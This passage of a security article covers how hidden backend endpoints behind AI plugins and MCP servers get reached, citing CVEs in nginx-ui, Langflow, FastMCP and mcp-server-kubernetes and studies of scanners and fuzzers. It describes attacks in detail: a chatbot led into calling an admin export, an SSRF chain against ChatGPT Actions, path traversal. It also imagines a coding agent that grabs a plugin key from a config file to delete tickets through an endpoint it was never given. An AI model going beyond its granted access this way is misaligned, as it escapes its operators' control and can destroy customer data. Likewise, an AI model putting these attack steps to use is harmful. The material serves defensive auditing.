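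An operation's HTTP method is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Two of the four most harmful operations in the table only read data, so an auditor who checked only operations that change data would miss both. A read-only key might still give access to the configuration and the feed of changed tickets, though many teams treat such keys as safe.

This ranking leaves out how likely each operation is to be misused, which depends on the flaws that the next two sections describe. Ranking by harm first makes sense because the auditor can do it before finding any flaws.

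### Old versions and forgotten hosts

Even a complete route table covers only one version of one API on one host. OWASP's 2023 list of API risks covers the wider problem under *Improper Inventory Management* (API9:2023). According to that entry, an API has a "documentation blindspot" if nobody can say which environment a host belongs to, who should have network access to it or which version it runs. An API also has one if its documentation is missing or outdated, or if there is no plan for retiring each version.

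In one of OWASP's scenarios, a social network limits how often a caller can guess the six-digit code for resetting a password. A separate component in front of the official API enforces the limit. A researcher finds a beta host that runs the same API without that component, tries codes until one works and can then reset any user's password. The reset operation was documented and intended, so an inventory of paths would have included it, but would not have shown that a second host offered it without the limit. Each entry in the audit should therefore include the host as well as the method and path.

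Old API versions create a similar problem. *API9:2023 不適切なインベントリ管理 (Improper Inventory Management)*, the Japanese translation of the entry, says that several versions may be connected to the same live database and that deprecated endpoints in an old version can give an attacker access to administrative functions. It rates the weakness as widespread and easy to exploit.

Suppose the helpdesk company had replaced an earlier API but left it running, with 70 operations that accept the same keys. The plugin's reachable operations would rise from 120 to 190 and its excess from 112 to 182, with no change to the plugin or the current API's route table. Some of the 70 would duplicate current operations, but the auditor should still count them because the old code may lack checks the company added later. The auditor can find old APIs by asking which hosts accept the plugin's key, searching the company's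 domain records, and checking the gateway's traffic for unfamiliar hosts and paths.

OWASP's entry also covers the data that an API sends to others. It recommends listing every integrated service along with its role, the data exchanged and how sensitive that data is. A plugin is such a service because it sends whatever it fetches to the chat application and its model. In the entry's second scenario, which closely resembles the Cambridge Analytica affair at Facebook, a consulting firm's app obtains consent from 270,000 users of a social network but collects private information about 50 million people, because the network also lets apps read the data of users' friends. The users could see that they were sharing their own data with the app, but the network's permissions also gave it data about people who had never consented.

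The audit needs repeating, since a new release of the plugin or the backend can add operations. The specification recommends that servers return tools in a consistent order, so a new recording is easy to compare with the last one. The route table and the results of the key test should also be compared with their previous versions.

### What automated scanners find and miss

Several products automate parts of the audit. Tenable's *MCP Server Tools Detected* (2025) describes a check in a commercial web scanner that reports when an MCP server exposes tools. The check covers only the first step of the audit, and Tenable classes its result as informational. ZAP, a free web scanner, tags its alerts with related OWASP risks. ZAP's *Alert Tag* page for API9:2023 lists two alerts, one for a vulnerable version of Swagger UI (a program that displays OpenAPI documents) and one for secrets exposed in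 an OpenAPI path. Neither alert compares an OpenAPI document with the routes the backend actually runs.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes another tool, mcp-sec-audit, which examines the plugin's own code and behavior. Its static method searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns associated with risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files. Its dynamic method runs the server in an isolated container, sends hostile inputs to its tools and uses a monitor in the Linux kernel to record the resulting commands, file accesses and network connections. With either method, mcp-sec-audit combines its findings into a risk score and suggests precautions.

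The researchers tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

| Servers | Found by static method | Found by dynamic method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in Python | 2 | 2 |
| 7 in JavaScript | 0 | 7 |
| All 9 | 2 | 9 |

The static method missed every JavaScript server because it can't yet analyze that language. An auditor who ran only that method on a JavaScript plugin would get a risk score of zero and could easily mistake it for a clean result.

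The dynamic test's nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine servers were vulnerable and the test couldn't measure how often the tool flags safe ones. Five of the seven JavaScript servers also received the same score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The score may therefore reflect something these servers have in common, such as how they start up, more than their flaws.

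Huang and colleagues also ran the tool on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. It flagged 367 (74.7%). The paper also claims a 100% detection rate, but that applies only to samples with explicit signs of a risky ability, which are what the rules look for. The lower figure is a better guide to what the tool would catch. Although the benchmark consists of attacks, 92.3% of the tool's risk ratings were low and the rest were medium.

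A much larger study gives an idea of how common such abilities are. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, collected 2,562 MCP servers from MCP Market, an online directory. They searched the source code for calls to sensitive functions of the operating system or programming language:

| Resource | Servers with such calls | Share of 2,562 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
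| System, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

A server can appear in more than one row. A plugin that wraps a web API has to use the network, so the network figure is not alarming in itself. It may be too low, since the researchers skipped third-party code and many plugins call their vendor through a library. The system figure matters more for an inventory, because someone who can make a plugin server run commands may be able to read its key, and the plugin's tool list would then no longer limit what they can do.

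Li and colleagues conclude that developer tools and less popular plugins deserve the most concern, but their counts don't establish this. The 626 sensitive calls they report for developer tools are the most of any category, but in every category the total is smaller than the sum of its four resource types. That can't happen if the figures count calls, but it would if they count servers, because many servers use several resources. Developer tools may come first only because there are more of them. The same doubt applies to the 1,837 calls they attribute to plugins with ten GitHub stars or fewer.

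Neither mcp-sec-audit nor the code search checks the permissions of the vendor's key. For the helpdesk plugin, both would probably report network access, and perhaps that the code reads a key from its settings. Like the coverage figures of Mastouri et al., their results would be the same if the key allowed only eight operations. Monitoring the plugin's connections wouldn't show the difference either, because an encrypted request to fetch a ticket looks much like one to delete it.

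## How hidden endpoints are reached without going through the plugin

Anyone who can connect to a plugin's backend can send it HTTP requests directly, bypassing the tool list, the chat application and the plugin's own checks. A script that calls a remote MCP server's tools directly also bypasses the chat application and any confirmation prompts it would have shown.

The flaws in this section arise because developers assume that only the plugin or the product's own interface will call the backend. This is true during development, when every request in the helpdesk company's test log comes from the plugin, with sensible input and the right key. But an HTTP request does not prove which program sent it. Anyone who learns the backend's address can try calling it from another program that sends the same headers as the plugin.

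The assumption caused trouble as soon as ChatGPT plugins existed. In March 2023, the security researcher Joseph Thacker, known as rez0, reported finding more than 80 unreleased plugins by altering a request that ChatGPT's website normally sends to its API. The website didn't display these plugins, but the API returned them. Exposing a list of unreleased plugins is not very dangerous, but the same mistake is far more harmful when it exposes an operation that changes a server.

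### Routes that check no login

nginx-ui is an open-source program for managing nginx, a widely used web server, from a browser. Its developers added an MCP server so that an AI assistant could change nginx's configuration on request. The server splits each conversation between two addresses, and both lead to the same code. Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, compared their protection in the source code:

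| Address | Purpose | Checks the caller's network address | Checks the login |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/mcp` | Opens the connection and returns replies | Yes | Yes |
| `/mcp_message` | Receives the tool calls | Yes | No |

The network check did nothing on a new installation. It compared the caller with a list of permitted addresses, but the list was empty by default, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026) confirms that nginx-ui treated an empty list as "allow all". (A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

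The flaw exposed 12 tools. Seven can change the server, for instance by editing configuration files or restarting nginx, and five read configurations and status. Since nginx handles all traffic to the websites behind it, an attacker who rewrites its configuration can send visitors' requests through another server and record their passwords. Pluto Security also describes how an attacker could capture an administrator's login, read the secret that nginx-ui uses to sign login tokens, and then forge a token for any user.

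All 12 tools were on the tool list, so an audit that counted only excess operations would have found none. The test without a credential would have revealed the problem.

It is less clear whether an attacker needs credentials. According to GitLab's entry, any attacker on the network can reach the tools without authentication, and Pluto Security also writes that no credentials are needed. But Pluto Security's walkthrough first uses a secret to open a connection and get a session identifier, and only the tool calls after that need no login. An attacker without the secret might therefore need somebody else's session identifier or another way in. Still, the secret can't have been much of an obstacle, because attackers were exploiting the flaw by March 2026, according to a Recorded Future report that Pluto Security cites.

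The fix added 27 characters of code to apply the existing login check to the second address. The maintainers also added a test that checks that both addresses refuse requests without a login. Pluto Security points out that this test would have caught the original mistake.

The sources differ on which version is safe. Pluto Security read the code and concluded that version 2.3.4, released on March 15, contains the fix. The CVE record lists versions up to 2.3.5 as vulnerable, so Rapid7 (2026) advised users to install 2.3.6, the newest at the time. Operators can run the maintainers' test against their own installation instead of relying on either version number.

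Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* reports that Pluto Security searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found over 2,600 publicly reachable copies of nginx-ui. The search identified the program by its icon, so the count includes copies that were patched or had a properly filled address list. It leaves out copies on private networks, where an attacker who is already inside could use the flaw.

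Installing the new version does not remove an attacker who got in earlier. Pluto Security tells operators to look for unfamiliar configuration files and changes in the logs. Its list does not include replacing the signing secret, although it reports that forged tokens would still work after the configuration is cleaned up. An operator who finds signs of an attack should replace that secret too.

### A login that admits everyone

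Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows, had a login check, but by default its auto-login feature signed every visitor in as the superuser, an account with full administrative rights, without asking for a password. This is convenient for someone running Langflow on their own computer, but on a server that other people can reach, it gives them the same rights.

IBM, which publishes Langflow's security bulletins, disclosed the problem on July 2, 2026. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), any caller who could reach the login address received a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow also allowed web pages from other sites to make requests to it, so a malicious page could steal a token through a visitor's browser. This may have put servers on private networks at risk too, because an employee's browser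 can reach them even when an outsider can't.

With that token, a caller could use operations that Langflow's developers had meant for trusted users. One operation checked whether Python code was valid, but IBM explains that parts of the submitted code ran during the check. An outsider could combine the two flaws to run commands on the server. Code validation sounds harmless, which is another reason to rank operations by their worst result.

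IBM disclosed two related flaws later in the year:

| Disclosed in 2026 | Flaw | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | Auto-login gives any caller a superuser token for 365 days (CVE-2026-9103) | 1.10.1, but the fix was incomplete |
| July 31 | An MCP address skips the login check for projects set to use OAuth (CVE-2026-8446) | 1.11.0 |
| October 28 | Auto-login still gives any caller a superuser session (CVE-2026-93680) | 1.13.0 |

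The October flaw was left over from the July one. Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that earlier fixes had shortened the tokens' lifetime but still let anonymous callers get them. An operator who installed version 1.10.1 in July, as IBM recommended, and kept the default setting remained exposed until version 1.13.0 came out on October 22, almost four months later. A second critical flaw in the October bulletin let attackers run code on the server through the MCP tool list.

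Langflow 1.13.0 turns auto-login off by default. This fix is more disruptive than a shorter token, which may explain why it came last. People who use Langflow without a password have to prepare their accounts for password login before they upgrade, or they may lock themselves out.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, notes that Metasploit, a toolkit for testing known vulnerabilities, has a module for the October login flaw. The module lists the tools that a Langflow server offers over MCP but doesn't run any code. Nobody had publicly reported attacks on the October flaws by early November. Trent does not think this justifies waiting, because ransomware campaigns had used an earlier missing-login flaw in Langflow.

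### A login check without a role check

A backend can check every login and still let ordinary users perform administrative operations, because it checks that the caller has a valid account but not that the account is allowed to use the operation. OWASP calls this flaw broken function level authorization and lists it as API5:2023 in its ranking of API risks.

Suppose an employee in the helpdesk company's sales department signs in to the ticket system, and the management console doesn't show them the button for changing roles. If the backend relies on the console to restrict role changes and accepts any valid login at `PUT /users/{id}/role`, the employee can send the request directly and make themselves an administrator. Likewise, leaving an endpoint out of a plugin's tool list doesn't block direct requests to it.

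OWASP warns developers not to rely on an operation's path alone to judge whether it is administrative. An administrative operation may sit among ordinary ones, and an operation whose path contains the word "admin" may have no protection. For example, OSV's *CVE-2026-57206* (2026) lists four unprotected routes in SimpleChat, a Microsoft application for AI conversations about a user's documents. The routes validated, tested and repaired the application's plugins, and three had `admin` in their paths.

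SimpleChat's documentation described these routes as protected. In Python web applications, a developer can attach labels to a route, and the labels in SimpleChat only described the login requirement for the OpenAPI document. The labels that enforce the requirement were missing. A simplified version of the administrative repair route shows the difference:

```python
@describe_security("login required")   # only adds a line to the documentation
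@login_required                        # refuses callers who have not signed in
@admin_required                        # refuses callers who are not administrators
def repair_plugin(name):
    ...
```

SimpleChat had the equivalent of the first label but not the other two, so both outsiders and ordinary users could call the routes. OSV classes the flaw as missing authentication and missing authorization. Its record lists a severity of 8.6 out of 10, mostly because of what a caller could alter. Version 0.241.206 of the Microsoft project fixed the flaw, and OSV published the record on July 16, 2026.

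An auditor would have found SimpleChat's flaw by sending each request without a key and then with an ordinary user's login, but not by reading its OpenAPI document alone.

A backend may also check the caller's login and role but not whose data the caller is asking for. OWASP treats this separately, as broken object level authorization. Langflow had this flaw in the endpoint that runs flows, which are workflows built by users. A logged-in user could run another user's flow by supplying its identifier, because Langflow never checked who owned it. A role check would have allowed the request, because running flows is a normal user action. SimpleChat similarly let a user retrieve another person's email address, name and picture from their profile (OSV's *CVE-2026-57205* lists 0.241.203 as the fixed version).

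| Check | What the backend has to establish | Case where the check was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The caller has a valid credential | nginx-ui's tool calls |
| Role | The caller may use this operation | SimpleChat's plugin administration |
| Ownership | The caller may use it on this record | Langflow's flows, SimpleChat's profiles |

Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig first saw an attacker exploit the Langflow ownership flaw on June 25, 2026. The attacker ran other people's flows with a prompt that asked for API keys, because flows often contain keys for model providers, cloud services and databases. Langflow had fixed the flaw in version 1.9.2.

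The same attacker put much more effort into another Langflow flaw, which could let outsiders run code on the server. Sysdig's researchers observed that on a server with a single owner, the ownership flaw adds nothing to what the code flaw already allows. It matters more on a hosted service with many customers, where each customer's code may run in an isolated environment, so running code in one doesn't give access to the others. The ownership flaw bypasses that isolation because the service itself runs the victim's flow with the victim's credentials.

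### Keys and addresses that leak

All of these checks can work correctly and still let in an attacker who has a valid key, because the backend can't distinguish a stolen key from the same key used by the plugin.

AI Engine, an add-on for WordPress, can turn a site into an MCP server so that an AI assistant can manage the site's content. For clients that couldn't send an access token separately, it offered an optional "No-Auth URL" that contained the token. WordPress publishes an index of the addresses in its API, and this URL appeared there with the token. Anyone who read the index could connect as the assistant and create an administrator account.

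The security company Wordfence disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-11749, in November 2025. It affected versions up to 3.1.3, and version 3.1.4 removed the address from the index. More than 100,000 sites used AI Engine, but only those with the option turned on were vulnerable. Updating does not invalidate a token that has already been copied, so the owner of an affected site needs to issue a new one.

Other leaks come through the server's files. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* describes a flaw that let logged-in users read any file on the server, including the secret for signing login tokens and the settings where developers often keep keys. Cornelißen advises anyone whose Langflow server was open to the internet to treat the keys stored there as compromised and replace them. The same advice applies to other plugin servers. If the helpdesk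 plugin's server leaked its key, the attacker could still use all 120 operations after the plugin was patched, until the company canceled the key.

A secret address offers even less protection than a secret key. Some developers put a debug operation on a separate, unannounced host with no login. But when a host gets a certificate for encrypted connections, its name usually appears in public certificate logs, which anyone can search. Addresses also appear in code repositories, package descriptions and the settings of every user's chat application. Unlike a key, an address can't be canceled without moving the service.

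### How many servers are open

The cases above show how these flaws arise but not how common they are. An early study of ChatGPT plugins, *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024), found severe flaws in how the APIs behind them checked logins and protected users' data. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), the most recent attempt to measure the problem in MCP servers, tested live servers instead of reading source code.

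Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs, code repositories, MCP directories and search engines such as Shodan. He checked up to 4,110 of them in each of four rounds during July 2026 and confirmed 640 MCP servers. He tested 414 of these with Corvus, a program he wrote, and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Some let an attacker send commands to a database, and others let an attacker make a server fetch addresses on its own private network. The next section explains the second kind.

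Of the 414 servers, 91.8% (about 380) had no OAuth, but they were not necessarily all open to everyone. A server without OAuth may check an API key instead, as the helpdesk company's backend does, or it may offer only public information and need no check. Having OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Because of its July 31 flaw, Langflow skipped the login check for exactly those projects that were set to use OAuth.

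The 414 servers Padilla tested may also be more open than the rest of the 640. A server that rejects unknown users is hard to test from outside, and if that is partly why Padilla didn't test the others, the 91.8% is too high for the whole group. But Padilla also cites an earlier scan by other researchers of 7,973 live servers, most of which lacked OAuth. So the general finding that few public MCP servers use OAuth seems sound, though the exact share is uncertain.

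Padilla also counted 687 tools that can run commands on the server without access controls. This count covers all the confirmed servers, including those that Corvus did not test, so it is weaker evidence than the 68 vulnerabilities. One server can have several of these vulnerabilities, so dividing 68 by 414 would not give the share of vulnerable servers.

Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in the third round, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, 72 hours later. He takes this as a sign that developers publish servers quickly and without a security review. It could also mean that many were experiments, or that free hosting services had shut down idle programs. A company that scans its own plugins once a year could easily miss servers that exist for only a few days.

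Padilla, an independent researcher, is the study's only author. At the time of writing, only 19 of the 68 advisories were public. He was holding back the other 49 to give the developers time to fix the flaws, so outsiders can't check most of his findings yet. He has published Corvus as open-source software, so others can repeat the measurements. Padilla did not choose the 640 servers at random, and they are only about 3% of the more than 21,000 that Censys, another internet search engine, had detected by May 2026.

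### Outsiders, users and AI agents

A caller who bypasses the plugin may be an outsider, an ordinary user or an AI agent (a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, often with little supervision). An outsider needs either an endpoint that requires no login or a leaked credential. An ordinary user already has a login, and often access to the company's network, so a missing role or ownership check is enough.

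An agent often starts with even more access than a user. A coding agent, for example, may run on an engineer's computer, where it can use the engineer's files, saved logins and terminal. It can send its own HTTP requests from the terminal, so it is not limited to the plugin's tools.

An agent can reach a hidden endpoint without an attacker or any intention to do harm. Suppose an engineer at the helpdesk company asks a coding agent to clean up duplicate tickets. The plugin has no tool for merging or deleting tickets, so the agent looks for another way. It finds the plugin's key in a configuration file, with the backend's address next to it, and deletes the duplicates with `DELETE /tickets/{id}`. It has completed the task, but with a key that nobody gave it for that purpose and an operation that the developer had left out of the plugin. If it misjudged which tickets were duplicates, it has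 also deleted customers' complaints.

An outsider can get the same result through prompt injection, using the agent to send requests from inside the network. Routes that rely on outsiders being unable to connect then lose their protection, including the helpdesk's internal operations if their developers left out the login check.

Telling an agent to use only the plugin may reduce the risk, but the agent can ignore or misunderstand the instruction, and the instruction doesn't change what the backend accepts. The backend itself needs to refuse the request, using controls covered in a later section. As things stand, the helpdesk's backend would accept the delete requests and log them under the plugin's key, so the company could not tell from the log whether the plugin, an employee or an agent had sent them.

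## How hidden endpoints are reached through the plugin itself

Even if a backend checks every login and keeps its address private, it can still carry out a request that nobody should be able to make, because the plugin sends it with a valid key. The plugin is then a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of whoever supplied part of the request's text.

In a normal helpdesk call, the model picks a tool and its arguments, and the plugin server's code picks the operation, so the model should not be able to reach the other 112 operations. It can reach them if the server lets it choose the operation, lets an argument redirect the request, runs a query the model wrote, or runs tools the server left off the tool list.

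### The server runs whatever the model asks for

*The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API*, by the security testing company AppSec Labs, describes a client's large customer-support system in which users talked to a chatbot. The model wrote its own HTTP requests rather than choosing from a fixed set of functions, and the server sent them to the client's internal APIs. When a tester asked for his account details, the model wrote a request for his record, as intended. He then asked it to fetch his account details and, after that, make an internal request for the full list of users. The model wrote both requests, the second to an administrative export operation, and the server ran them, giving the tester other users' data.

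The testers also had the chatbot request an export from the payments system, which was on a different internal host. The server tried to fetch it, though AppSec Labs does not report whether any data came back. Even the attempt shows the chatbot could reach beyond one API to other addresses on the company's network.

AppSec Labs names neither the client nor the model, and it sells the kind of test it describes. It also imagines an attacker gaining full control of the client's cloud, which goes further than anything its testers did. But the main finding is easy to believe, since any server that sends whatever requests a model writes would behave this way.

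A less obvious version of the flaw can occur in a plugin that does use function calls. The developer has to connect the name in the model's call to a function in the code, and there is a tempting shortcut:

```python
# Unsafe: runs any method of the API client, including ones no tool describes
result = getattr(api, call["name"])(**call["arguments"])

# Safer: runs only the functions in the table
TOOLS = {"get_ticket": get_ticket, "add_comment": add_comment}
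result = TOOLS[call["name"]](**call["arguments"])
```

Suppose the helpdesk's API client has one method for each of the 120 operations. In the first version, the model can call all of them, although it was given descriptions of only eight. A model given `get_ticket` might well call `delete_ticket` by accident. In the second version, that call produces an error. MCP libraries usually keep a table like the second version's, so the first version's shortcut is more likely in code that a developer wrote from scratch.

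The table limits which operations the model can choose, but not whose data it can request. In the chatbot's ordinary requests, the model filled in the user's ID number. A server that trusts that number has the same weakness that exposed ticket 977 in the helpdesk. The server should take the user's identity from the login session and give the model no parameter for setting it.

### An argument changes where the request goes

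Even if a server chooses the operation itself, it can send the request to the wrong place if an argument ends up in the address. A flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests to an address of the attacker's choice is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). It is dangerous because the server can often reach internal systems that the attacker can't.

Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found such a flaw in ChatGPT while building a custom GPT, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*. The builder of an Action supplies the API's address, which OpenAI did not properly check. A "Test" button in the settings then sent a request to that address from OpenAI's own infrastructure (Underhill, 2025, *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*).

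Krut aimed for Azure's Instance Metadata Service. Programs running in Microsoft's cloud use this internal address to get information about their machine, including access tokens. Two safeguards stood in his way:

- OpenAI accepted only encrypted (HTTPS) addresses, and the metadata service uses unencrypted HTTP. Krut entered an HTTPS address that redirected to the metadata service, and OpenAI's server followed the redirect.
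- Azure refuses metadata requests that lack a particular header. The Action's authentication settings let builders choose the name and value of a header for their API key, so Krut used them to add the one Azure wanted.

Krut received a valid token for Azure's management API. The HTTPS rule failed because OpenAI applied it to the address he typed, not the one the server finally contacted. Azure's header rule helps against attackers who control only an address, but Krut also controlled a header.

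OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it quickly. Neither article reports that Krut used the token, so it is unclear how far an attacker could have gone. A person typed the settings and pressed the button without involving the language model, so better defenses against prompt injection would not have stopped the attack.

Microsoft had a similar problem in Copilot Studio, its product for building AI assistants. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how researchers bypassed the product's existing SSRF protection and used its web requests to reach its metadata service and internal databases.

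The simplest fix is to have no such parameter. The helpdesk's API always has the same address, so the developer can put it in the server's configuration, where neither the model nor a user can change it. A plugin that has to fetch addresses that users supply needs to check the destination again after every redirect. Underhill also recommends a list of approved destinations and firewall rules that block internal addresses, which would still apply if the plugin's own check failed.

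#### Paths and command options

An argument can redirect a request without containing a full URL. FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers, can generate tools from an OpenAPI document. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) reproduces the technical details of a critical flaw in how FastMCP built URLs.

For a path such as `/api/v1/users/{user_id}`, FastMCP replaced `{user_id}` with the argument unchanged. It then passed the result to a standard Python function that treats `../` as "go up one level", as a file system does. An argument with enough `../` sequences could therefore direct the request to any other path on the backend. FastMCP sent the request with the plugin's authorization headers.

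According to GitLab, restricting access to safe functions was the component's main security control, and the flaw bypassed it completely. Suppose the helpdesk's developer had cut the OpenAPI document down to eight operations, generated tools from it with a vulnerable version of FastMCP, and declared the ticket number as text. An attacker could then have used `get_ticket` to read from the debug and internal operations, which the document left out. The flaw let an attacker change the path but not the HTTP method, so a GET tool could reach only other GET operations. In the helpdesk's API, those still include two of the four operations the audit ranked most harmful.

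The recommended fix is to encode the argument before putting it into the path:

```python
# Before: a slash in the value becomes part of the path
path = template.replace("{id}", str(value))

# After: a slash in the value becomes %2F and stays inside the value
path = template.replace("{id}", quote(str(value), safe=""))
```

Python's `quote` function leaves dots unchanged, so the form of the value is worth checking too. The helpdesk's hand-written `get_ticket` declares its parameter as `id: int`. If the server enforces that type, the value can't contain a slash or a dot.

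FastMCP 3.2.0 fixed the flaw. MITRE's official record, *FastMCP OpenAPI Provider has an SSRF & Path Traversal Vulnerability* (2026), lists two severity scores. The project gave it 10 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs no login. Red Hat, which includes FastMCP in some of its products, gave it 8.5 and described the attacker as authenticated. Both scores could be right, because only some MCP servers require a login. Red Hat also had to issue its own update for one affected product, Satellite 6.18. A company may therefore have a vulnerable copy of FastMCP inside another vendor's software without having installed the library itself.

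The same kind of mistake can occur with command lines. The MCP server mcp-server-kubernetes lets an AI assistant manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, through its command-line program, `kubectl`. On a command line, a word that begins with a dash is usually an option, not data. According to OSV, versions before 3.9.0 accepted resource names and types that began with a dash, which let attackers bypass a check for dangerous options. An attacker could use one such option to make `kubectl` contact their own server and send it the operator's token.

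That token would then work without the plugin. California's cybersecurity center (Cal-CSIC) warns in *Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes* that an attacker could take over the whole cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages, and move on to any other clusters that share the credential. It advises operators to install the developer's update as soon as possible.

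### A tool accepts free-form queries

Some tools take a query as an argument, so the model writes a small program and the server runs it. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers, looking at how they communicate with their backends. It published flaws in three, all connected with databases:

| Server | What the server failed to check | What happened next |
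|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | The database name, which it added to the SQL query | Apache issued a patch on December 30, 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | Anything after the first word of the query, and the caller's login | StarTree, its developer, added an optional login in October 2025 |
| Alibaba RDS | The caller's login | Alibaba decided not to fix it |

The Doris server had the most elaborate protection of the three. It verified each user's token, assigned the user a clearance level and checked each query before running it. But the check did not cover the database name, one of the query function's five parameters. The server put that name at the front of the query, so an attacker could write SQL in the name field. The check also examined only the first part of the query. Anyone with access to a connected client could therefore run arbitrary commands on the database.

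The Pinot server required queries to begin with `SELECT`, the SQL keyword for reading data. Such a query can read any table, including ones the developer never meant the assistant to use. The server also accepted HTTP connections without a login, and the flaw received a severity score of 10. Akamai warns of a "full remote takeover of the database", but its description supports only the claim that an outsider could read all the data. It doesn't explain how a `SELECT` query would give control of the database. StarTree's login option blocks outsiders if operators turn it on, but Akamai found the weak query check still in the code.

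The Alibaba flaw is a missing login, like those in the previous section. The server's one tool searches stored descriptions of database tables, and anyone who can connect can use it. So only two of the three cases concern free-form queries. Three flawed servers out of 300 is not a reliable failure rate. Akamai calls the three representative of a broader problem but doesn't say how many others had weaknesses or how many its tool might have missed.

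The fix depends on what the tool is for. A database name should match an entry on a short list of permitted names, because databases generally can't accept a name as a separate parameter the way they accept a value. If users need only a few kinds of query, the developer can write those queries and let the model supply the values. For example, a helpdesk tool called `tickets_by_status` would need only a status.

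Some plugins, such as an assistant for data analysts, need to accept free-form queries. A stricter text check is a poor solution for these, because SQL offers many ways to write the same thing and the check has to recognize them all. A database login that can read only the tables the analysts need is more reliable, because the database refuses everything else, however the query is worded.

### A hidden tool still runs when called by name

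PortSwigger's warning that a tool missing from the list might still run came true in mcp-server-kubernetes, the same project that had the command-line flaw.

The server has settings that restrict the assistant to read-only tools, to non-destructive tools, or to a list of permitted tools. The documentation presented all three as access controls, but MITRE's record describes the access control as "effectively cosmetic". According to the advisory in Corgea's *MCP Server Kubernetes*, the server applied the settings when a client asked for the list of tools but not when a client called one. Anyone who knew a restricted tool's name could therefore call it, and the names were public because the project is open source.

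Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found the flaw. The advisory reports tests of all three settings on a live cluster. Under each setting, the deletion tool was missing from the list but still worked when called directly. Other hidden tools could run commands inside a program's container or manage the cluster's machines. An access token could protect the server as a whole, but it did not limit which tools a caller could use, so somebody with permission only to read could also delete.

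CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer security response center, dates the advisory to May 21. Version 3.6.0 fixed the flaw by applying the same filter to calls as to the list. In simplified form:

```python
def list_tools(caller):
    return [tool for tool in TOOLS if allowed(caller, tool)]

def call_tool(caller, name, arguments):
    if name not in TOOLS or not allowed(caller, name):   # the missing check
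        raise PermissionError(name)
    return TOOLS[name](**arguments)
```

Using one `allowed` function in both places also keeps the two rules from diverging. An operator who upgraded only to version 3.6.0 still had the command-line flaw, which the project fixed in 3.9.0.

Hiding tools can be safe when the backend enforces the same limits. GitHub's server hides the tools that a classic token doesn't cover, but GitHub's API would refuse those operations anyway, so the shorter list is only a convenience. With mcp-server-kubernetes, the harm a hidden tool could do depended on the permissions of the account the server used. Corgea notes that test installations often run it with full control of the cluster. If an operator chose the read-only setting but left the account unrestricted, the cluster's permissions would not block a call to a hidden tool.

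An auditor can test for this flaw on a copy of the system by turning a tool off, confirming that it has gone from the list, and then calling it by name. A correct server returns an error.

### What a study of 253 bugs adds

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent test of how tools handle bad arguments. It used fuzzing, which means sending a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see what goes wrong. GPT-4.1 first read each tool's description and selected relevant checks from a set of 74. The fuzzer then tested each tool for 60 seconds and reported a problem when it detected the tool doing something forbidden or accepting an input it should have rejected.

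The program reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates. This left 253 bugs in 118 of the 273 servers they could test. Only some of these have anything to do with hidden operations:

| Type of bug | Number | Could it expose hidden operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns text from the input without making it safe to display | 115 | No |
| Reads or writes files outside the permitted folder | 64 | Indirectly, if a file contains the key |
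| Lets the input forge lines in a log | 58 | No |
| Sends requests to addresses it should refuse (SSRF) | 7 | Yes |
| Sends a sensitive local file elsewhere | 5 | Indirectly, if the file contains the key |
| Runs commands hidden in the input | 3 | Indirectly, if the commands can read the key |
| Leaves a temporary file behind | 1 | No |

Of the 253 bugs, only the seven SSRF bugs (less than 3%) let an argument change a request's destination. Another 72 could lead to hidden operations if an attacker obtained the plugin's key. The remaining 174 are a different problem, so citing all 253 as evidence about hidden endpoints greatly overstates the case.

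Yet seven is probably too low a count for plugins like the helpdesk's, because the study could hardly test them. Many servers were dropped because they needed a credential or a backend, and some that stayed in the sample had the same problem. The researchers ran 123 tools on a server for the content management system Sitecore, and all but one failed at login. An AI model that reviewed the code instead flagged four Sitecore tools for putting an unprotected identifier into an API path, which is the FastMCP mistake. Nobody has confirmed those four by running them.

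The selection of checks also missed 13 real bugs, which Ananto and colleagues found when they ran all 74 checks on every tool. Five of these were cases of SSRF in a single WordPress server. They deliberately did not count it as a bug when a tool runs code as its documented purpose. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves out the most open-ended tools.

### When an attacker needs prompt injection

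Most of the cases above did not require prompt injection, although it often dominates discussion of plugin security. The deciding factor is whether the attacker can make the calls themselves.

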